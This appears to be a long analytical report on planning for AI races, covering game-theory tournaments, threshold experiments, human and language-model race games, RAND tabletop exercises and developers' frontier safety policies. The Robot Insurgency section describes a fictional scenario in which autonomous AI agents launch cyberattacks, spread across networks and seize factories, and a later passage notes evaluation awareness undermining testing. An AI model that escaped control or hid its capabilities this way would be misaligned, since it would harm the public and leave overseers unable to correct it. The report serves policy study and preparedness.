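A tournament ranks strategies against one particular set of opponents. Knight and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponents matters by adding every possible combination of up to four strategies from a library of 209 others, which gave nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

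This is close to RDM, with sets of opponents in place of futures, and tit for tat looks robust. However, at least 63 of the 67 programs in each of those tournaments came from the original field, which was full of cooperative programs modelled on the first winner. When all 272 strategies played together, none of Axelrod's entries finished in the top 15. Most of the leading strategies came from machine learning. They cooperated with one another and seem to have exploited weaker programs. Testing a plan in millions of futures can therefore give false confidence if the futures are too much alike.

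Ranks also exaggerate the differences in score. Borufsen's program came 16th in the large tournament, the best result for any original entry, but its average score of 2.735 was 2.4% below the winner's 2.802. It also came second in Knight and colleagues' rerun of the original tournament and beat tit for tat when they added noise. A planner who wanted an acceptable result against almost anyone could reasonably have chosen it over both winners.

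Borufsen's program works much like an adaptive plan. It normally plays a form of tit for tat, with extra rules for getting out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks how often its opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be choosing at random or defecting most of the time, the program switches to defecting.

Players in the tournaments always survive their mistakes. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat loses the first round and then defects too, so the loss has very little effect on its total score in a match of 150 rounds. But a developer that trusts a rival once and loses a decisive lead may not get another chance to respond.

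### An unknown danger point

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players know what each outcome is worth. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when people don't know how much cooperation they need to prevent a disaster. Their experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, were about climate change but had the same structure as a race towards an unknown safety threshold.

In the 2012 experiment, students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, everyone lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges weren't binding.

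When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the other nine to contribute their shares would pay €6 to avoid losing €15. Most of these groups reached the threshold. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once a group had 100 chips, each additional chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, the chip was worth about €0.20 to the player who contributed it and €2 to the whole group, but it cost €1, so every player would want somebody else to pay. Contributions fell sharply, and disaster became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

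The 2014 experiment varied how uncertain the threshold was. With the payoffs above, a player whose chip might decide whether the group reaches the threshold gains by paying €1 for it only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply around a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow but almost never did when it was wide.

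This is discouraging for AI, because Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful results assume that both companies know where danger begins, and experts disagree enormously about that. Safety research that narrows the disagreement but leaves it large might not change anybody's behaviour. Governments could instead agree on a precise limit, such as an amount of computing power, with a penalty for exceeding it. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know exactly when they had crossed it. The experiments didn't test such a rule, and it would work only if the penalty were large and likely enough to matter.

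### People in an AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game that later researchers adapted for experiments on AI races. The players in the original were virtual and copied whichever strategies earned more. In each round, a player chooses "Safe" or "Unsafe" AI development. Unsafe development is faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it raises the player's risk of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

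Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an idealised AI race. Each participant represented a company and played against one unknown competitor. The researchers recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

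A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

| | Competitor plays Safe | Competitor plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever was ahead then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner's risk of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who suffered a setback lost all their earnings from the race. The loser faced no risk. Players could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

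The researchers registered their main predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently than their model predicted. The table compares people's choices with the average earnings of pairs who always made the same move.

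| Maximum setback risk | Earnings each if both always play Safe | Earnings each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

People played Unsafe more often in the 10% group than in the other two. That was hardly reckless, since a pair that always played Unsafe earned slightly more there than a pair that always played Safe. Surprisingly, people made just as many Unsafe choices at 90% as at 60%, although doing so cost them much more.

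Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations and found that the clearest was the opponent's last move. In one version of their main analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. At those odds, someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would play it about 70% of the time. The association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. People who began with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play Unsafe later.

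The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Falling behind may therefore tempt people to take risks when both sides have been playing safe, but the data don't show that it generally makes them less safe.

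The researchers planned all of these analyses after seeing the data, and the variables together explain only a small part of people's choices. A rival's last move also depends on everything that came before it, so the association doesn't prove that one Unsafe move causes the next. A follow-up could test this by having a computer opponent play Unsafe at random.

Because the loser faced no risk, a player could also avoid all risk by staying slightly behind. Real accidents could hurt rivals and bystanders too, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

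### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same race and compared them with the human participants. Several of the models were small and cheap, but the set also included Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often each played Unsafe in the first five rounds. A statistical model then used five facts about the race to predict a player's next move, and the table also shows how heavily it relied on one of them, the opponent's last move.

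| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | Predictive weight of opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73 to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly seemed to respond to its opponent, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have thought it a good substitute for a human player. People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found 11 typical patterns, although about 13% of the sequences, including half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People showed all 11 patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two.

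Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% across the three levels suggests that it also mostly played Safe at 60%. Unlike people, Opus 5 made the choice at each level that earns more if both players make it. Its opponent behaved the same way, so this doesn't show how Opus 5 would treat an aggressive rival. The matching behaviour also inflates the 43% in the table, because the opponent's last move mostly reflected the risk level.

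Instructions that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. Human players' own willingness to take risks, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. If a developer let an AI system make decisions in a race, a few words in the system's instructions could affect those decisions more than the actual danger.

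It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving it a card with the immediate consequences of each move raised its Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules hadn't changed. The seven models may be better at this, but they weren't given the same check, so some of their choices could be mistakes.

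For now, analysts shouldn't use a single language model to stand in for an unknown rival in a simulation. The simulated rival would have that model's habits, and its consistent behavior could make analysts too confident about how real rivals behave. Using several models with varied instructions would give a wider range of opponents, which would help analysts find weaknesses in a plan but not estimate how likely each opponent is.

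### From players to companies and states

The prize in the race between human participants was worth £2. With so little to lose, they may have gambled out of curiosity or boredom, which could explain why they took the same risks at 60% and 90%. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily make people more cautious. Executives with billions at stake would presumably study the odds more carefully, but they would also have more to gain by winning, and investors or ministers would be pressing them to win.

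The participants also decided alone and had at most two minutes for each move. A company has lawyers, safety staff and a board, and a government has several agencies that may disagree. These groups can catch an impulsive decision, or delay a sensible response until it is too late. Exercises with officials are closer to this setting, but give researchers less control over the situations participants face.

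The most serious gap is that players knew the payoffs, the size of the danger and how far ahead their opponent was. A developer usually knows none of these precisely. The players didn't know their opponent's strategy, so these races test uncertainty about the rival, but they hardly test uncertainty about the technology. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments do address the second kind, and cooperation broke down in them even though players knew the exact range of possible thresholds, which people don't agree on for AI.

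Because of these differences, the experiment's numbers, such as the 56% rate of Unsafe play, shouldn't be used to estimate how often AI companies will cut corners. The tendency to answer an opponent in kind is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in the race despite small stakes and anonymous players, and Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often play versions of tit for tat in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A planner therefore has some reason to expect that an Unsafe move will provoke another, and some hope that restraint will be reciprocated, but can't tell from this tendency whether a particular rival is an exception.

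Analysts could also use the experiments to choose the rivals' rules in a simulation of pacing, instead of inventing them. The simulation could include rivals that copy the last move, start aggressively and then copy, ignore the danger, or speed up only when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments. An experiment in which players can agree to pace, but see each other's moves late and sometimes wrongly, would be much closer to the choice developers face.

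## Tabletop exercises and proposed national strategies

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and talk through a simulated crisis. Exercises about AI often involve current or former officials, but the organisers can't say what would have happened if a group had chosen differently.

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that governments should prepare for AI crises. Officials could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these events took. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive.

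### How a "Day After AGI" exercise runs

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises bring together 10 to 16 people for two hours, with no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the tabletop exercises. Players face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs them, and they discuss what is happening and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse. The players recommend a new response and review their first one, and some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record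 which questions the recommendations depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

By October 2025 RAND had held 52 runs of nine scenarios. RAND's Rich Girven put the total at more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out at about 13 players per run. By August 2026 RAND had held hundreds of runs, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

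RAND has also published summaries of larger groups of games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each cover 26 games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. A scenario about business and civil society appears in both 26-game summaries, so adding the figures could count some games twice.

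### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories. AI models have hacked real companies during tests, but on a far smaller scale.

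RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025. The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What the response needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China is the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
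| A rogue AI system | Lock down networks before the system spreads | Fast, close cooperation |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players therefore wanted faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

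An invented example shows how long a president could rely on protective steps like these. Suppose only China or a rogue AI system could be responsible, and the options have these payoffs:

| Response | China attacked | A rogue AI system attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 60 | −100 |
| Cooperate with China | −40 | 60 |
| Protect systems and investigate | 20 | 20 |

Confronting China has the highest expected value if the president is more than 75% sure that China did it, and cooperating does if the president is less than 40% sure. In between, protecting systems and investigating is best. But an investigation gives the attacker time to strike again. If the delay lowers the value of investigating by 15 points whether or not China did it, this middle range shrinks to between 55% and about 66%. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive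 responses. A government that can trace an attack in a day instead of a week may therefore avoid having to respond before it knows who was responsible.

The four runs had 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The mix varied a lot, from one official among 12 players in the third run to 11 officials and no analysts in the fourth. Every group asked who was responsible and wanted better ways to find out. This is only somewhat reassuring, because RAND had designed the first turn to hide the attacker and these reactions were to be expected.

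The players agreed less about what to do next. Their ideas for counterattacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

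### Disagreements about what matters most

Finding the attacker would settle much of the argument in Robot Insurgency. Other exercises depended on beliefs that are much harder to check during a crisis. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks the US government for support.

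Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. All the players had the same briefing, so their disagreement looks like the deep uncertainty that robust planning is meant for. The exercise gave them no way to compare their proposals, whereas an RDM study would have tested each proposal under the other players' assumptions.

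*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a tabletop exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Two central questions were whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is one of the more robust proposals from any of the exercises, because a government that never faces an AI-designed virus could still use the surveillance to detect a natural one.

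In Intelligence Rising, an older exercise, players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise relations, and losing players sometimes turned to force. Good outcomes generally required coordination, but players found this difficult and often deceived each other.

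Planners can learn more about rivals from Intelligence Rising than from RAND's standard exercise, because players in Intelligence Rising respond to one another. The evidence still depends on what facilitators noticed and remembered. The rules also shape the results, since players will fight over a lead if the designers make it valuable. Planners can therefore use the games to identify plausible failures, but they can't treat the share of games that ended badly as the probability that a real race would end badly.

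### When a government has backed the developer

Three European exercises added a conflict of interest. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. To act against the company, ministers would have had to admit a failure of oversight and harm an asset they considered strategic. They also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on the company's account of the risks.

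In the second turn, a competitor released a model with equivalent capabilities, few safety restrictions and public weights. A government could put pressure on FlowGPT's maker, but this gave it no control over copies of the competitor's model on other people's computers. A plan that relied on the maker's cooperation would have failed partway through the crisis. Before anyone has built a simulation, an exercise like this can help robust planning by exposing an assumption that a plan depends on.

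The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or an ordinary security problem. They wanted the government to agree on triggers for escalation beforehand. The Colorado River states had such triggers but still had to negotiate in a hurry when the planned cuts proved too small, so officials would also need to test the planned response.

### Preparations wanted in several crises

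Players made some of the same requests in exercises about very different crises. The table includes RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI, first through an influence campaign and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The table combines what players asked for with what RAND recommended after the games.

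| Preparation | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Government capacity to analyse AI systems, preferably without relying on the developer | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, the three European exercises, the economic and societal games |
| Earlier detection of attacks or faster identification of attackers | Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare |
| Better protection for critical infrastructure | Robot Insurgency, the three European exercises |
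| Thresholds or emergency powers agreed in advance | The three European exercises, the economic and societal games |
| Ways to coordinate quickly with other countries | Robot Insurgency, the three European exercises, Societal Warfare |

The Robot Insurgency players also wanted communications that a rogue AI system could not compromise, and a private channel to China for discussing such a system. The channel would cost little to set up and could help in every row of the earlier table, even if the US used it only to find out whether China denies an attack. In the economic games, the proposed emergency powers included financial support that would start automatically once job losses passed a threshold. This resembles an adaptive plan, with the labour market as the signpost.

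The first item in the table has the widest support, and the case for it doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes. Independent experts can keep the government from subsidising a company that exaggerates what its system can do, and they might find a danger that a company conceals. But they would face the same problems with evaluation awareness as the developers' own testers, so a government could pay for this capacity and still get the wrong answer.

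People can also agree on these preparations more easily in an exercise than when they are setting a budget. RAND set out to collect the capabilities and plans that players wanted, so it was bound to end up with a list. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities but don't say what any of them would cost. Each exercise begins with a crisis, which makes preparation look more valuable than it would to someone weighing it against schools and hospitals in a year without one.

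The evidence that plans are missing is stronger. When the Robot Insurgency players wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, because they didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline. Some of the players had held senior government posts. A suitable plan might exist in the government, but it would be of little use if the president's advisers didn't know about it.

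### Why exercises can't pick the best strategy

RAND writes both turns of its scenarios in advance. The AI agents in Robot Insurgency spread regardless of whether the players spent the first turn isolating data centres or preparing to fight China, so the second turn doesn't show which decision was better. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so players never find out whether it would have accepted their offer of cooperation.

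Smith and colleagues intend to give some later groups ready-made plans to criticise and extra capabilities, such as quick tracing of the attack. RAND could learn more by choosing at random which groups get the extra capability. If groups that could trace the attack quickly reached agreement sooner or changed their minds less often in the second turn, that would be decent evidence that the capability helps people decide. RAND would need far more than four runs and would have to use the same scenario in each, whereas in 2025 it adjusted the scenario between runs.

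RAND also hopes that enough runs will help it judge which policies are best. More runs would show which policies experienced people prefer, but not which ones work, since a thousand players can share a mistaken belief about how China or an AI system would behave. To test the policies, RAND would need opponents who respond to them, or a simulation that works out their consequences under many different assumptions.

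### Riding out the transition

Several analysts have proposed US strategies meant to hold up in many futures. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with the RAND vice president Jim Mitre, suggests testing them by whether they avoid "over-optimizing" for any one of the hard security problems that AGI would create. Mitre and his co-author Joel Predd identified five such problems. A crash programme to build AGI might protect the American lead, but it could push China to race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of an uncontrolled system, but it might let China get ahead.

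Frelinger and Mueller propose an AGI Rideout strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that rivals could not easily disrupt it, and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the AGI race or slow it down. They drew inspiration from the Cold War, when certain strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

In the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says most of the argument applies to any comparably advanced AI, whether or not it fits a particular definition of AGI. This is a strength because the government could act without first settling when AGI will arrive.

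The strategy suits futures in which the main danger is a frightened or aggressive state. It helps less with an American system that its own developer can't control, because it doesn't change the pace of development. It could even make that problem worse, because a network of data centres designed to keep working under attack might also be harder for its owners to shut down, and the Robot Insurgency players wanted to isolate data centres quickly. Planners could reduce this risk by prioritising backups for hospitals, power and water, and by building reliable shutdown controls into any data centre they protect.

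If the first country to build AGI does gain lasting dominance, and that country is China, resilience may not be enough to protect the United States. Frelinger and Mueller think that believing in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. They may be right, but the belief could still be true, so a robustness test should include a future in which China gains lasting dominance this way.

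### Resilience as an advantage

Jackson makes a broader case for resilience, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly linked, with little spare time or capacity, a problem may spread before people understand it. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to add to this problem because companies will put fast, unpredictable systems into networks that are already complex.

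Jackson divides the competition over AI into five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for AI technology, to use AI for military power and intelligence, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. He argues that a country good at preventing and recovering from AI accidents would have an advantage in all five. Companies, local authorities and individuals could do some of this work without waiting for national policy.

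He illustrates this with four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but accidents, misuse and disruption reduce them by different amounts. None covers a future in which AI's benefits are small. Resilience might still be worthwhile then, particularly if it also protects against ordinary cyberattacks and storms, but a government that had spent heavily on AI-specific measures would have wasted some of its money. A country also can't recover from human extinction, so resilience would help against that only by stopping smaller accidents from escalating to that point.

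Jackson mostly sets aside who within a country gains and who loses. A strategy could therefore bring the nation large net benefits, and so succeed by his measure, while the people who lose their jobs bear most of the harm. Players in the economic games worried about this and warned that job losses could outpace retraining and unemployment support. They also found no easy answer to competition with China, since faster AI adoption could worsen unrest at home and slower adoption could lose the country its position abroad. A planner who measured unemployment and public support separately from total benefits would be more likely to notice where the strategy fails.

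*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing documents on AI strategy, sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States, and suggests several "no-regret" steps as initial foundations. It makes sense to begin with steps like these while politicians are still arguing about the larger strategy. But the six strategies could share an assumption that turns out to be wrong. If all six assumed that American companies would stay in the lead, for example, a step could suit every one of them and still be useless in a future where China is ahead. Planners would therefore also have to test the steps against different possible futures.

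### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a much more confrontational approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called its central idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". States would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance, by covertly damaging training runs or, at the extreme, physically attacking data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying for dominance. The rest of the strategy is to stay competitive and keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips from spreading.

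The argument is meant to hold whether or not the rival can control its AI. If the rival loses control, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everybody else. Other states would have a reason to intervene in both cases, so they wouldn't need to predict how the system will behave. But the system could also turn out to be much less powerful than they feared, in which case an attack would cause a needless crisis.

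Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
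- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it, which gives each side a reason to hurry.
- Both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and either might attack by mistake.

The first objection applies less to covert sabotage, since spoiling one important training run wouldn't require hitting hundreds of sites. But covert sabotage is also a weaker deterrent, because a rival that doesn't expect it won't fear it, and one that can repair the damage in a month may decide to carry on. A larger attack would frighten the rival more, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

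The risk of mistakes seems harder to answer, because it builds up over time. Suppose each side has a 3% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to gain a decisive lead, and attacks whenever it does. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years is about 46%. The 3% is invented, but a policy that has to work for a decade would need a much lower rate. Root (2026) reports a different gloomy result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in his models until he adds dangers that both sides share.

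If deterrence failed, the harm would fall on many people who had no say in it, including those in countries that aren't developing advanced AI. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty not to expose anyone to grave harm. She would rule out strategies that carry a catastrophic and irreversible risk before weighing national advantages. Defenders of MAIM could reply that letting a rival build superintelligence unopposed also carries such a risk. Planners applying her rule would then have to compare the dangers of acting and not acting, which they disagree about.

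Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI and make its society more resilient. He thinks this could work because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single step would then give one side control over the other or justify a war.

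He acknowledges that this could change if AI crossed a single, profound threshold, although he thinks resilience would soften the shock. Forecasters who expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years would consider a sudden jump much more likely than he does. If they are right, a country that had relied on promises and gradual progress might have very little time to adapt. MAIM is designed mainly for sudden progress and Resilient Equilibrium mainly for gradual progress, and neither proposal includes a test of how badly it would do in the other case.

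Some parts of Mazarr's plan may also conflict. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect it from attack, but he also wants each side to reassure the other. The more successfully China or the United States hid its data centres, the less the other would know about its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before one company can see the other's progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Active defences and spare capacity would conflict less with reassurance, because they don't require a country to hide its data centres.

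### When a hedge looks like a threat

The engineer Eric Drexler raises an objection that applies to most of these strategies. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he warns of a security dilemma in which one state's sensible hedging looks like aggression to another. He adds that certainty about who will win the race could be dangerous, because the losing side might see it as a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

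A precaution is more alarming if an aggressor would be more likely than a peaceful state to take it. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is planning to attack. It believes the United States would certainly hide its data centres before attacking, and that there is a 40% chance it would hide them even if it were peaceful. If China learns that the United States is hiding them, its estimate should rise to about 38% by Bayes' rule. The United States would be about equally likely to install backup generators in hospitals in either case, so learning about them should leave the estimate at about 20%.

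By this standard, biological surveillance, independent testing of AI systems and the measures against everyday accidents in Jackson's proposal should cause little alarm. Some parts of AGI Rideout, such as restoring power quickly after an attack, threaten nobody, but its ways to defeat a rival's AI-enabled weapons could look like preparation for a first strike, even if the United States only wants to deter one. MAIM is meant to be threatening, so its supporters have to show that fear would make rivals hold back rather than work faster and in secret.

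Drexler suggests that rivals begin with low-risk cooperation on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. He calls these "zero-regret" options because neither side would have to give up its current position to explore them. States could, for example, develop ways to check that a weapon stays within agreed limits without revealing how it works. The term understates the risk a little, because he also says that the technical knowledge would have competitive uses, and a rival could join mainly to learn from it. But that would do much less harm than a mistaken attack, and either side could stop cooperating if the other abused the arrangement.

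## What developers' safety policies did in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI developers had to use their frontier safety policies. These are public plans with built-in triggers, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

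### The policies as adaptive plans

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

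Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic activated the third level for some models in May 2025. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has relied more on regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also has rules for outside review of those reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which Mengesha describes as internal alerts that lead to stricter safety requirements.

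| Developer | Signposts | Triggers | Prepared actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability tests; since August 2026, wider automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | High or Critical capability; a serious alert that staff can't dismiss within 30 minutes | Hold back release; add safeguards during development; pause the activity |
| Anthropic | Capability tests and risk reports | Thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons | Stronger safeguards; a pause only under conditions that depend on rivals |
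| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | Critical Capability Levels | Stronger safeguards, or no deployment without them |

A developer can also move its own triggers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both of the dangers in the table. Planners are supposed to revise an adaptive plan as they learn, but changing the thresholds makes later events harder to interpret. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its stock-market listing. To judge whether that happened early or late, an outsider would have to know whether the model would have crossed the old threshold sooner.

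Goals with deadlines are easier to check. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to become at least as good as the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but others would have noticed if it had moved the deadline.

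### What they did when the signals came

The table below relies mostly on the developers' own accounts. OpenAI described its response to Astra, a model it was then developing, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). It explained its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote about the company's plans in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

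| Signal | What the policy required | What the developer did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: OpenAI's models approach High in biology | Safeguards before release | Announced stronger safeguards and more testing | None, since it acted before the threshold |
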